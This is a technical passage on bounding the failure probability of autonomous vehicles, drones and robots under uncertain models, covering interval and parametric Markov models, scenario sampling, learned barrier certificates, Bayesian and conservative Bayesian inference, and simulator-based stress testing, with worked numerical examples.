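A Bellman recursion calculates the value of a long run from the value of a run one step shorter. The robust version does this with the worst probabilities in the set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a game against an adversary called nature, which picks the probabilities to minimise the system's reward. For safety, nature instead picks them to maximise the probability of failure.

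Let Vₖ(s) be the highest probability of failing within k steps from state s. It is 1 if s is a failure state. For every other state, V₀(s) = 0 and

Vₖ₊₁(s) = max Σ P(s, s′) Vₖ(s′),

where the sum runs over the next states s′, and the maximum is over all probability distributions P(s, ·) that respect the intervals for state s. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the lowest failure probability instead. Here the policy of the system under test is fixed. Developers who are still choosing the policy add a minimum over actions in front of the maximum, which finds the policy with the best worst case.

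For intervals, a short procedure finds the maximum. The upper limits usually add up to more than 1, so not every next state can receive its upper limit. The procedure first gives each state its lower limit, then distributes the remaining probability in order of danger, starting with the state with the highest Vₖ. Each state receives probability until it reaches its upper limit or none is left. This is optimal because moving any probability from a more dangerous state to a less dangerous one would lower the sum.

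For example, suppose a vehicle can move to three states, and degraded perception is more dangerous than normal operation. The lower limits on the transition probabilities add up to 0.86, which leaves 0.14 to distribute among the states.

| Next state | Interval | Lower limit | Extra | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0.01–0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Degraded | 0.10–0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
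| Normal | 0.75–0.90 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |

Failure is assigned 0.04, which brings it to its upper limit. Degraded perception is assigned the remaining 0.10, which brings it to 0.20 rather than its limit of 0.30, because normal operation must keep at least 0.75. The order can change between steps of the recursion, since a state that is harmless with two steps left may be dangerous with fifty.

Suppose that each probability in the recurring example could be half or double the modeller's value, so that a lies between 0.01 and 0.04 and b between 0.05 and 0.2. The lower limits from degraded perception are 0.05 for failure and 0.8 for recovery. Assigning the remaining 0.15 to failure gives the worst case, b = 0.2. From normal operation, the worst case assigns the spare 0.03 to degraded perception, so a = 0.04. With one step left, the worst-case failure probability is 0.2 from degraded perception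 and zero from normal operation. From normal operation, it is 0.04 × 0.2 = 0.008 with two steps left and 0.96 × 0.008 + 0.04 × 0.2 ≈ 0.0157 with three. Repeating this calculation gives the bounds for longer runs.

| Steps | Lowest failure probability | Modeller's values | Highest failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 1.8% | 6.8% |
| 50 | 2.4% | 9.2% | 31.7% |

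The chain with a = 0.04 and b = 0.2 is in the set and gives 31.7%, so no valid bound for this set could be lower. The narrower intervals from the vehicle records give a range of about 3.3% to 20%, with 95% confidence if the structure of the chain is right.

The recursion lets nature change its choice at every step, even in a state it has visited before. That makes no difference in this example, because the same values are always the worst. Suilen and colleagues cite a proof that it also makes no difference to the probability of ever reaching a given state in an interval Markov chain. It can matter for a run of fixed length. The recursion then still gives a valid upper bound, but the bound may be higher than any fixed model would produce. The model checkers PRISM and Storm can solve interval MDPs, and *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024) describes a package that speeds up the calculation.

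### When separate worst cases cannot happen together

The recursion chooses the worst probabilities separately in each state. This is justified if the set of models is rectangular, meaning that a choice of probabilities in one state never restricts the choice in another. Suilen and colleagues distinguish a weaker form, in which the probabilities for different actions in the same state may depend on each other but different states are independent.

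Real uncertainties often break the assumption that uncertain probabilities can take different values independently at each state. Suppose a drone must pass two gates in the same valley. At each gate, the wind pushes it left with probability p or right with probability 1 − p, and it crashes only if the wind pushes it left at the first gate and right at the second. The modeller knows only that p is between 0.4 and 0.6. Since p is the same at both gates, the crash probability is p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. If p is allowed to differ between the gates, the worst case is p = 0.6 at the first and p = 0.4 at the second, which gives a crash probability of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

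The lower bound is also too loose. With one fixed p, the crash probability can't fall below 0.24, but the interval calculation's separate choices bring it down to 0.16. A fixed p therefore leaves a range of one percentage point, while the interval calculation leaves a range of twenty. The overestimate compounds when a failure requires several such pairs of events. For ten pairs in a row, the interval calculation's worst case is 1.44¹⁰, or about 38, times the true one.

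People accept this because rectangular problems are much easier to solve. Suilen and colleagues summarise results for discounted rewards showing that evaluating a policy against a convex rectangular set, such as a set of intervals, takes polynomial time. Without rectangularity, the problem is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works in general.

### Models with shared parameters

A parametric MDP represents the dependence between transition probabilities directly, by writing them as formulas in a few shared parameters, such as wind strength. Substituting numbers for the parameters gives an ordinary MDP. In the drone example, the two probabilities are p and 1 − p, so every model in the set uses the same value of p at both gates.

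Dependence between uncertain parameters can greatly change the bounds. In the three-state example, suppose a and b are uncertain because nobody knows how sensitive the vehicle's sensor monitor is. A sensitive monitor reports degraded perception often, including many mild spells, while a less sensitive one reports only the serious spells. If the product ab stays at 0.002, then a = 0.04 goes with b = 0.05, and a = 0.01 goes with b = 0.2. The 50-step failure probability then lies between 9.0% and 9.3%, compared with 2.4% to 31.7% when a and b vary independently over the same intervals.

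Calculating the failure probability as an exact function of the parameters takes a lot of computation for large models. *PAC Approximation and DIRECT Optimization for Parametric Markov Models* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that policies add to the computation because the best policy can change from one region of parameter values to another, and each region then needs its own formula.

The scenario approach avoids the formula by sampling. A tester draws N sets of parameter values independently, solves the model for each, and uses the results to bound the share of unseen models that would violate the requirement. This requires a probability distribution over the parameters, not just a range. *Robust Verification of Stochastic Systems* (Badings, 2025) distinguishes these two cases as stochastic and set-bounded uncertainty.

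*Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) gives two such bounds. In the simpler one, the tester sets the threshold at the worst failure probability among the N sampled models. With confidence β, at least a share (1 − β)^(1/N) of all models have a failure probability no higher than this threshold. This is the same rule as for clean runs, applied to whole models instead of runs. Covering 99% of models takes 459 samples at 99% confidence and 917 at 99.99%. The number of samples needed doesn't depend on how many states or parameters the model has, although each sample takes longer to solve when the model is larger.

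The other bound is for a threshold set in advance, which some of the samples may violate. It has the same form as the exact bound for a proportion, except that Badings and colleagues also divide the permitted error by N. This seems stricter than necessary, because the number of violations follows a binomial distribution when the threshold is set in advance.

The main benchmark is a drone carrying a payload across a valley with obstacles. The model has about 10,000 states and 900 random parameters, which describe how the weather affects the drone in different zones and how it changes during the day. The drone must have at least a 90% probability of reaching the target safely. With a uniform distribution over weather conditions, it can meet this requirement on at least 90.6% of days, with 99.99% confidence. When northbound or westbound wind was twice as likely as wind in other directions, the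 figure fell to about 77%. Sampling and solving 5,000 models took 9.5 minutes. (The text gives the sample size as 1,000 at one point, but the width of the published bounds fits 5,000.) Without the division by N, the 90.6% would be about 91.3%, so the division lowers the bound by only about 0.7 percentage points here.

The 90.6% is the share of days on which the drone's probability of crashing is guaranteed to be at most 10%. There is no guarantee for the other days, so the guaranteed success rate over all days is only about 81%, the product of 90.6% and 90%. The benchmark also assumes that the drone knows the day's weather and can use a different policy for each sampled model. A tester assessing one fixed policy should hold it constant across the samples, and would probably get a lower figure.

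The samples also have to come from the right distribution. For weather, which varies from day to day, a tester can use years of records to estimate how often each condition occurs. The true value of b in the three-state example is fixed, so a tester must decide how plausible each value is before sampling it.

Chi and colleagues use the same sampling idea to approximate the whole function from parameters to failure probability. They fit a polynomial to the solved samples and compute an error margin that holds, with a stated confidence, for all but a small fraction ε of the parameter values under the sampling distribution. An engineer can then plot the polynomial or search it for dangerous values without solving the model again. On 2,997 benchmarks, they compared their earlier search method with DIRECT, an algorithm that repeatedly divides the parameter space into smaller boxes. DIRECT solved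 fewer of the benchmarks, but where both methods worked, it was usually faster and often found slightly better values. The polynomial method's main weakness for safety is that the most dangerous parameter values could lie in the fraction ε that the guarantee leaves out.

### Certificates learned from samples

All these methods need a model with known states or a known formula. Some recent methods try to prove safety from recorded transitions alone. Many of them use a barrier certificate, a function h of the system's state that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. After every possible step, h must also be at least γ times its previous value, for some fixed γ between 0 and 1. If the system starts in the safe set, h therefore stays at or above zero after every step, and the system never leaves the set.

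Proving that the condition holds for every state and disturbance normally requires an accurate model. Wu and colleagues instead sample states from the safe set, observe where the system goes next from each, and look for an h that satisfies the condition on all the observed transitions. If they find one, then with confidence 1 − δ, at least a fraction 1 − α₁ of the states in the safe set have a probability of at least 1 − α₂ of remaining in the set at the next step.

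The scenario approach first bounds the share of state–disturbance pairs that violate the condition at some small α. If more than α/α₂ of the states each had a violation probability above α₂, the overall share would exceed α, so the share of such states is at most α₁ = α/α₂. This requires many samples. With ten unknowns to fit and 99.99% confidence, the sample-size formula that Wu and colleagues use gives about 384,000 transitions for α₁ = α₂ = 1%.

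Two other versions use many disturbances observed from each sampled state. They give stronger guarantees, and one lets the required safety probability vary from state to state. But they require returning the system to exactly the same state repeatedly, which is easy in a simulator but very hard on a road. All three versions assume that the disturbances are independent and follow the same unknown distribution at every step. A gust of wind that lasts several seconds violates this assumption unless the state includes the wind.

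Wu and colleagues present the one-step guarantee as one to reapply at each step, and acknowledge that it does not guarantee safety for every trajectory. Even if every state were certified, a 1% chance of leaving the safe set at each step could compound to a 63% chance of leaving it within 100 steps. The uncertified states are a separate problem because, in the basic set-up, α₁ measures their share of the safe set's volume, not how often the system visits them. One per cent of the volume could be the strip of road just before a junction, which the car crosses on every trip.

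Other data-driven certificates cover many steps, or an unlimited number. According to Wu and colleagues, these certificates typically need strong prior knowledge, such as a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the next state can change when the current state changes slightly. This limit lets a finite number of samples cover the points between them. Wu and colleagues consider guarantees this strong generally infeasible without such prior knowledge. Driving software may not have a small Lipschitz constant, because a tiny change in the camera image can switch it from driving on to braking.

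### Are the bounds too cautious?

The most common complaint about worst-case bounds is that they are too pessimistic to be useful. A range of 2.4% to 31.7%, for example, is too wide to settle whether to release a vehicle. Suilen and colleagues acknowledge that the standard analysis can be overly conservative when some models in the set are more likely than others. However, when *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (2022) computed policies from intervals learned from data and ran them on the process that had generated the data, its predictions of their performance were conservative but reliable.

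How much of the pessimism can be avoided depends on its source. Wide intervals may just reflect a lack of data. With ten times as many vehicle records and the same proportions, the range for the three-state example would shrink from 3.3–20% to about 7–12%. Better statistics can have a similar effect without more data. For the original records, Hoeffding's inequality gives intervals for a and b that start at zero and widens the range for the failure probability to 0–38%, because it does not account for the lower variance of estimates for rare events. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) describes the statistical methods in leading algorithms as quite naive and reports that better ones cut the number of samples by up to two orders of magnitude. Some of the pessimism in older results therefore comes from crude formulas.

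More data can't remove pessimism that comes from impossible combinations of values. In the drone example, if the range of p were narrowed to between 0.49 and 0.51, the worst case could still combine 0.51 at one gate with 0.49 at the other. Badings and colleagues make this objection to interval models of weather and of communication networks, where the rate of lost messages does not depend on what the sender is doing. Shared parameters are the right remedy, provided the modeller knows how the probabilities are related. If the sensor monitor's sensitivity only partly explains why a and b are uncertain, the range of 9.0% to 9.3% is unjustifiably narrow.

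Coarse states also make the worst-case bound pessimistic. Suppose two-thirds of the spells of degraded perception come from a dirty camera and lead to failure with probability 0.05, and the rest come from low sun and lead to failure with probability 0.2. The average is still 0.1. If the model has a single degraded state with an interval that covers both causes, then in the worst case every spell has the low-sun failure probability, and the 50-step failure probability is 17.6% with a = 0.02. Splitting the state in two and using the known proportions brings it back to 9.2%, but leaves less data for each state. Of the 100 recorded spells, about 33 would be low sun, with perhaps seven failures, and the 95% interval for that state would run from about 0.09 to 0.39.

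The same trade-off arises when the modeller divides continuous positions and speeds into regions. *Data-driven Interval MDP for Robust Control Synthesis* (2024) gets its intervals by counting how many samples of the random noise would carry the system into each region. The intervals in such models may also have to cover differences between points in the same region. Smaller regions reduce those differences, but halving their width in four dimensions multiplies the number of regions by 16.

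Worst-case bounds can also be too low. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* that a provable guarantee applies to the model, not the actual system. The three-state chain assumes that degraded perception never lasts longer than one step. Suppose it actually continues with probability 0.8 at each step, and that failure and recovery each have probability 0.1. Both a = 0.02 and b = 0.1 are then well inside their intervals, but the true 50-step failure probability is about 35%, higher than the worst-case bound of 31.7%. A modeller could detect the mistake by counting how often degraded perception lasted more than one step in the records.

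## Averaging over possible models with Bayesian methods

A worst-case range of failure probabilities, such as 3.3% to 20%, does not show how likely the 20% is. Bayesian methods address this by assigning a probability to every possible model. They start with a prior, a distribution that expresses how plausible each model is before the data, and update it with the data to get the posterior. Since each model has its own failure probability, the posterior over models also gives a distribution for the failure probability.

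### Updating transition probabilities from counts

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each value of b by its likelihood, which is the probability of the data if that value is right. In the vehicle records of the three-state example, 10 of 100 spells of degraded perception ended in failure, so the likelihood is proportional to b¹⁰(1 − b)⁹⁰. The usual prior for a single probability is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to b^(α−1)(1 − b)^(β−1). Multiplying the two gives another Beta distribution, so updating only requires adding the counts to the prior's parameters, which changes Beta(α, β) to Beta(α + 10, β + 90).

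A Beta(1, 1) prior, which is flat between 0 and 1, gives a Beta(11, 91) posterior. Its mean is 11/102, or 0.108, and 95% of its probability lies between 0.056 and 0.175. For a, the 100 degradations in 5,000 steps of normal driving give a Beta(101, 4901) posterior, with a mean of 0.0202.

When a state has more than two possible successors, the Dirichlet distribution replaces the Beta. It has one parameter for each next state, and updating again adds the observed counts to the parameters. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, write each parameter as r + aW, where r is the number of times the transition occurred, a is the transition's assumed probability before any data, and W is the weight of the prior, measured in observations. They note that W is typically the number of possible outcomes, which is equivalent to one imaginary observation of each.

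The number of imaginary observations in the prior matters most for transitions that never occurred. Suppose the modeller allows a direct jump from normal operation to failure, which the 5,000 recorded steps do not contain. With one imaginary observation of each of the three outcomes, the mean probability of a jump is 1/5,003 per step, which adds roughly one percentage point to the 50-step failure probability. If the modeller instead divides a single imaginary observation equally among the three outcomes, the addition is about a third of a percentage point, even though the records are the same.

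Herd and colleagues mainly address a different weakness of simple counting. Using a single failure probability for, say, a pedestrian detector means treating every encounter as alike, so good performance in clear weather can mask poor performance in heavy rain. Their method keeps a separate count for each combination of conditions. When the system can't tell which conditions it is in, the method splits the observation between combinations, so a missed pedestrian might count as 0.7 of a failure in rain and 0.3 in dry weather. Each combination then has less data, so its prior has more influence on the estimate.

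### The distribution of the failure probability

For all but very small models, sampling is the practical way to compute the failure probability from the posterior. The tester draws a value for every uncertain parameter from its posterior, solves the resulting model, records its failure probability, and repeats this thousands of times.

In the three-state example with flat priors, the 50-step failure probability averages 9.9%, and 95% of the posterior lies between about 5% and 16%. The failure probability has about a 5% chance of exceeding 15%. The range is narrower than the 3.3–20% that the interval calculation gave for the same records, mainly because that calculation combines extreme values of a and b, which sampling rarely does. The narrower range also depends on the priors and on the assumption that errors in a and b are independent.

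If the tester can only run the model as a simulator, each sampled model needs its own set of runs to estimate its failure rate. With 100 runs per model, chance scatters the observed failure rates by about three percentage points, as much as the uncertainty about a and b does, so a plot of the results would be much too wide. Using 10,000 runs per model reduces the scatter from chance to 0.3 points. A tester who wants only the average can use a single run per sampled model, since the chance variation averages out over many models.

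### Why the average parameter gives the wrong answer

Inserting the average value of each parameter into the model, instead of sampling, can give a badly wrong result when a failure requires several events that depend on the same unknown parameter. The error is small in the three-state example, where this shortcut gives 10.0% instead of 9.9%.

Suppose a vehicle fails if its sensor drops three readings in a row, and the dropout rate p is either 0.02 or 0.08, with equal probability. Dropouts are independent once p is fixed, so three given readings all drop out with probability p³. That is 0.08 in 10,000 at the lower rate and 5.12 in 10,000 at the higher one, and the average is 2.6 in 10,000. Cubing the average rate, 0.05, instead gives 1.25 in 10,000, less than half the correct figure.

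The calculation with the average is wrong because it does not update the estimate of p after each dropout. The first dropout has probability 0.05. After it, the higher rate is four times as likely as the lower one, so the probability of a second dropout is 0.068. After two, the probability of a third is about 0.076. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 2.6 in 10,000.

The direction of the error depends on how the failure probability curves. For a function that bends upwards, such as p³, inserting the average gives too low a result, by Jensen's inequality. The probability of failing at least once in a long run bends downwards as it levels off towards 1, so inserting the average overstates the risk. This is why the three-state example gave 10.0% rather than 9.9%.

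An unlikely model can still account for most of the risk. If the sensor delivers 50 readings without a dropout, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 4%, and the average of p³ falls to about 0.29 in 10,000. Nearly three-quarters of that average comes from the higher rate, so an engineer who discarded that rate as improbable would greatly underestimate the risk.

Inserting averages sometimes gives the exact answer. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) give an example with a camera, a lidar and a radar in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, which describes the safety case for BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. The car brakes if at least two of the three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians, which with flat priors gives average miss rates of 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002.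 Combining these gives a probability of 1.1 in 100,000 that the car fails to react. This result is exact because the three rates are separate unknowns and each appears at most once in any product. Werling and colleagues calculate that testing the complete system as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, a hundred times as many encounters.

That saving depends on the assumption that the sensors miss pedestrians independently. Werling and colleagues adopt this assumption for a first analysis and examine its failure in a separate step of their framework. Suppose that 1% of encounters are in dense fog, where each sensor misses with probability 0.1, and that each misses with probability 0.001 otherwise. Each sensor then misses about two pedestrians in 1,000, which is consistent with the data, but at least two sensors miss together in about 2.8 encounters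 per 10,000, about 26 times the estimate.

### Unknowns that a whole fleet shares

Vehicles that share an unknown are subject to the same effect as the weapons stockpile in the National Academies' example. The dropout example shows how this affects the number of failures.

If 10,000 vehicles each go through one sequence of three critical readings, the expected number of failures is 2.6 whether each vehicle's sensor has its own dropout rate or all the sensors come from one batch with the same unknown rate. However, the probabilities of no failures and of many failures are very different between the two cases.

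| | Separate rates | One shared rate |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Probability of no failures | 7% | 46% |
| Probability of ten or more | 0.04% | 1.8% |

Ten or more failures are nearly 50 times as likely when the vehicles share the same unknown dropout rate. A record with no failures is also much more common, so a manufacturer could easily mistake a fleet with a doubtful sensor for a safe one. But the manufacturer also learns about the sensor faster. If one vehicle fails on its three readings, the higher dropout rate becomes 64 times as likely as the lower one for every vehicle with that sensor, which is a good reason to act on the first failure.

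### A verification framework for robots

*Bayesian learning for the robust verification of autonomous robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) uses Bayesian updating to let a robot recheck its plans during a mission. The model is a continuous-time Markov chain, which gives each transition a rate per unit of time instead of a probability per step. The method treats regular events, which the robot may observe many times, differently from singular events, such as catastrophic damage or the completion of a one-off task.

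For a regular event, engineers supply a guess at the rate, λ₀, and a weight t₀, which is the length of observation they consider the guess to be worth. After n events in time t, the posterior mean of the rate is

(t₀λ₀ + n) / (t₀ + t).

Experts may disagree about both numbers, so the framework accepts a range for each and calculates the lowest and highest posterior means that the ranges allow.

A singular event has not happened yet, so the only data are a length of time t without it, which has probability e^(−λt) if the event's rate is λ. The engineers state only how probable it is that λ lies in each of a few bands. Infinitely many priors fit these probabilities, and the framework finds the lowest and highest posterior mean among them. The ranges for all the rates go into an interval version of the Markov chain, which is similar to an interval MDP but in continuous time. A model checker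 then calculates a range for the probability that the mission fails.

Zhao and colleagues demonstrate this in a simulated mission in which an underwater vehicle inspects six mooring chains of floating wind turbines and, where necessary, cleans them with a water jet. The vehicle should clean as many chains as possible while keeping the probability of catastrophic damage to at most 5% and the expected energy use within what is left in the battery. The vehicle repeats the calculation before each cleaning attempt. At the third chain, all eight candidate plans were feasible at first, and the vehicle chose the one that would clean the most chains. Seven plans remained feasible after one failed attempt, and five after a second. The third attempt succeeded. By the time it reached the last chain, the vehicle had cleaned three chains, skipped one, and found one that did not need cleaning.

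The prior for failed cleaning attempts was weak enough for the vehicle to learn quickly. The prior mean was at least 0.0163 failures per unit of time, and it carried the same weight as 10 to 20 units of observation. With the lowest value of each, one failed attempt in 20 units of time more than doubles the mean rate, from 0.0163 to 0.039.

The engineers assigned about 88% probability to a damage rate below one or two in a hundred million, and about 10% to rates up to ten times higher. This leaves 1–2% for all rates above that, with no upper limit. By the framework's formula, after 1,000 units of time without damage, the highest posterior mean is about four to eight in a million, which is hundreds of times the rate the engineers considered most likely. Nearly all of that mean comes from the 1–2% assigned to the highest rates. In the published results, plans are marked infeasible for breaking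 the energy limit, not the damage limit, so the mission does little to test this part of the method.

Zhao and colleagues state that the true rates of singular events lie within the estimated intervals, but their theorem bounds only the posterior mean. A true rate can lie well above its posterior mean, and putting a mean into a non-linear model can mislead in the same way as using the average dropout rate. They tested the estimator for regular events with a true rate of 3. When the prior range excluded that value, the estimator needed many more observations to recover if engineers had given the range a large weight. They also acknowledge that the computation grows with the number of unknown parameters, that building the Markov chain takes expertise, and that even partial priors can be hard to establish.

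### When there are few failures or none

The main objection to Bayesian methods in safety work is that the prior largely determines the answer when failures are rare. To see how large the effect is, we can compare the flat prior with Jeffreys' prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), both of which people use when they claim to know nothing about the parameter. Statisticians favour Jeffreys' prior because it leads to the same conclusions whichever scale they use for the parameter.

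| Data | Flat prior: mean | Flat prior: 95% upper limit | Jeffreys' prior: mean | Jeffreys' prior: 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 failures in 100 | 0.108 | 0.162 | 0.104 | 0.158 |
| 0 failures in 3,000 | 0.00033 | 0.0010 | 0.00017 | 0.00064 |

The choice of prior hardly matters after ten failures, but with none, Jeffreys' prior halves the estimate and lowers the upper limit by more than a third, although neither prior is based on engineering knowledge. Priors based on real opinions can differ far more than these two.

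Bayesians can reply that the other methods have the same problem. The rule for clean samples gives almost the same upper limit as a flat prior, with a difference equivalent to one run in 3,000. Anyone who reads that limit as "the failure rate is 95% likely to be below 0.001" has therefore in effect adopted a flat prior. This is a fair point about how people interpret confidence bounds, but it doesn't help an assessor choose a prior.

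### Conservative Bayesian inference

Lorenzo Strigini, Bev Littlewood, Xingyu Zhao, Kizito Salako and others have developed a compromise called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the few beliefs that the evidence can support, and the method finds the prior that gives the worst result among all those consistent with those beliefs.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to the fatality rate of self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. Suppose a company aims to make its car 100 times safer, and its assessor is 90% confident before any road tests that it has succeeded. The assessor then wants to know how many miles the car must drive without a fatality to give 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as a human driver.

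The worst prior consistent with this belief has only two points. It places the 90% exactly at the company's target, the least favourable value that still counts as success. It places the other 10% just above the human rate, where the car is unacceptable but hardest to tell from an acceptable one. The odds that the car is acceptable start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. Driving n miles without a fatality multiplies the odds by e^(n × 1.08 × 10⁻⁸), since the two rates differ by 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ per mile. Setting this factor to 19/9 gives n ≈ 69 million miles.

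A widely cited RAND Corporation study, which used the classical bound without a prior, required 275 million miles. The conservative method requires 476 million if the assessor starts with only 10% confidence. The break-even point is just under 50%, and an assessor who starts with less confidence than that needs more miles than the classical calculation requires.

The figure of 69 million is comparatively low because the road tests in this example only have to raise confidence from 90% to 95%. Most of the case for safety therefore depends on the initial 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from simulations, from verifying a simple backup system that can stop the car, or from the record of similar systems that passed similar checks. To the extent that it comes from simulation, errors in the simulator enter the assessment through the prior.

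For a somewhat stricter claim, 4.12 fatalities per billion miles, one fatality raises the requirement to 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a flat prior. The worst prior now places the 90% on the lowest rate that the assessor considers possible, here 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. A car that safe would almost never have a fatality, so the one that occurred is strong evidence that the car is less safe. The requirement therefore depends on a lower limit that nobody can measure, and raising that limit tenfold, to 10⁻¹⁴, would cut the requirement by about 560 million miles.

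The worst prior also depends on the claim. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the worst prior for the probability that software will handle its next m demands without failure. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system essentially never fails, and the system then completes 3,000 runs without failure. For the claim that its failure rate is below 0.001, the worst prior places the remaining 10% just above 0.001. Under that prior, the chance of a failure in the next 3,000 runs is only about 0.5%. For predicting those next 3,000 runs, the worst prior places the 10% at about 0.00024. A system with that failure rate would complete 3,000 runs without failure nearly half the time, so it could plausibly have passed the first 3,000 and still fail in the next. The chance of a failure is then 2.6%, so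 an assessor who reused the first prior, thinking it conservative, would underestimate the risk by a factor of five.

The method also assumes that runs are independent and equally risky. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work in which small departures from this assumption significantly affected the conservative results. Because the assumption is part of the likelihood, searching over priors does not protect against errors in it.

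### Whether a prior can justify less driving

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to reduce the real-world driving needed to validate driver assistance and automated driving. It concludes that choosing Bayesian statistics does not in itself justify less test driving.

Betschinske and colleagues take as their reference case an automatic emergency brake that must not brake without cause more often than some acceptable rate A. By the rule for clean samples, 95% confidence requires driving a distance of 3.00/A without such an event. A Bayesian calculation with a flat prior on the rate gives exactly the same distance. With Jeffreys' prior, the distance is about 1.92/A, which is 36% shorter. They object that this reduction comes from the extra weight Jeffreys' prior places on rates near zero, and that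 nothing known about the brake supports that weight.

They recommend keeping the flat prior until there is an accepted way to justify another. This is sensible as a cautious convention, but it isn't neutral. A prior that is flat in events per kilometre is far from flat in kilometres per event, and there is no obvious reason to prefer one scale over the other.

A justified prior would need a documented reason for its shape and its parameters. ISO 21448, the international standard on the safety of intended functions, allows manufacturers to use knowledge from earlier vehicle programmes and expert knowledge of similar systems. According to Betschinske and colleagues, no standard method exists for turning such knowledge into a prior without introducing errors that nobody can reliably measure. Manufacturers would also have to show that the knowledge still applies, because even a small change to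 the software or architecture can greatly alter a system's behaviour.

The conservative method can calculate how much more testing that last doubt requires. In an example from Zhao, Salako and colleagues, the old version of the car has driven the required 69 million miles without a fatality. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further road tests. If the assessor is 99% sure, the new version needs about 19 million fatality-free miles, and at 80% it needs about 170 million. The last figure is more than the old version needed because the assessor no longer has a direct 90% belief that the car meets its target, only a weaker belief that the new version is no worse than the old.

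## How an uncertain model changes the search for failures

To fix a system, engineers need to see how it fails, and a failure probability alone doesn't show this. They usually get examples by running a search algorithm in a simulator, which finds failures much faster than waiting for them to happen by chance. The algorithm treats the simulator as correct, so if the simulator makes one kind of crash too easy or too probable, the search tends to find that kind first.

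### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, set it up as an MDP in which the tester makes the decisions. At each step, the tester picks a disturbance, such as an error in the car's measurement of a pedestrian's position. The system under test reacts, and the simulator moves to a new state. A reinforcement learning algorithm takes the tester's role and learns over many runs which disturbances lead to failure. The aim is to

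maximise P(s₀, a₀, …, sₜ, aₜ) subject to sₜ ∈ E,

where each s is a state, each a is a disturbance, and E is the set of failure states.

Reinforcement learning adds up rewards, but the probability of a path is a product, so the method uses logarithms to turn the product into a sum. The reward for each step before the failure is log P(a | s), which is closer to zero for more likely disturbances. The reward is zero for reaching a failure and a large penalty for running out of time without one. Any failure therefore scores higher than a run without one, and the most probable failure has the highest total. In the three-state example, with natural logarithms, the direct path to failure scores log 0.02 + log 0.1 = −6.2. Adding a detour into degraded perception and back lowers the score to −10.2.

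An untrained algorithm rarely causes a collision, so developers often add guidance to its training. In an example with a car approaching a crosswalk, the penalty for running out of time also grows with the final distance between the car and the pedestrian, so the algorithm can learn from near misses.

The model affects this calculation in two ways. The simulator determines which sequences of disturbances end in failure, so an error in it can produce false failures or hide real ones. The disturbance model P(a | s) determines how those sequences rank, so an error in it changes which failures the search ranks as most likely. Koren and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scenario. They also warn that the search can settle on a failure that is more likely than similar ones but not the most likely overall.

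Developers sometimes reward a substitute for probability. In the crosswalk example, the reward uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how many standard deviations a disturbance lies from its average. Under this reward, a four-step run with a single disturbance of four standard deviations scores the same as a run with four disturbances of one standard deviation each. If the disturbances are independent and normally distributed, the second run is about 400 times as likely. A search with this reward can therefore fail to return the most likely failure even if the disturbance model is exactly right.

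Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) extend the method to ships in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*. They test a ship's collision avoidance against several other ships steered by the search algorithm. Parts of such a simulation can come from different suppliers as sealed programs, so the algorithm can't see the full state. It therefore uses a neural network that retains information from earlier observations. The reward discourages abrupt changes of course to keep the other ships' behaviour realistic. This should remove the most unrealistic collisions, but a smooth course isn't necessarily a common one. Ranking the remaining collisions by likelihood would require data on how ships actually sail.

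### Sampling the distribution of failures

Searches for the most likely failure tend to converge on one kind of failure. An alternative is to sample failing trajectories in proportion to their probability, using the distribution p(s | s ∉ ψ) of trajectories s given that they violate the requirement ψ.

In the three-state example, about 68% of the failures within 50 steps happen in the first spell of degraded perception, and the rest follow at least one recovery. These proportions depend on the model. If a were 0.04 instead of 0.02, only half of the failures would happen in the first spell.

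*Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2023) treats this sampling as a Bayesian problem. The disturbance model is the prior, the run's failure is the data, and the result is a posterior over disturbances. The model itself is held fixed.

The main difficulty is that every safe run has probability zero under the target distribution, so an algorithm that starts from a safe run can't tell which changes would bring it closer to failure. Delecki and colleagues therefore replace the sharp boundary between safe and failing runs with a gradual one. They score each run by

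log N(Δ(s) | 0, ε) + log p(s),

where Δ(s) is the run's distance from failure, and N is a normal density with a small variance ε. A near miss now scores better than a run in which nothing happened. Software calculates how the score changes with each disturbance, and a method called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses these gradients to take large steps towards probable failures. Because a single sequence of samples can get stuck on one kind of failure, they run 10 to 30 sequences from different starting points.

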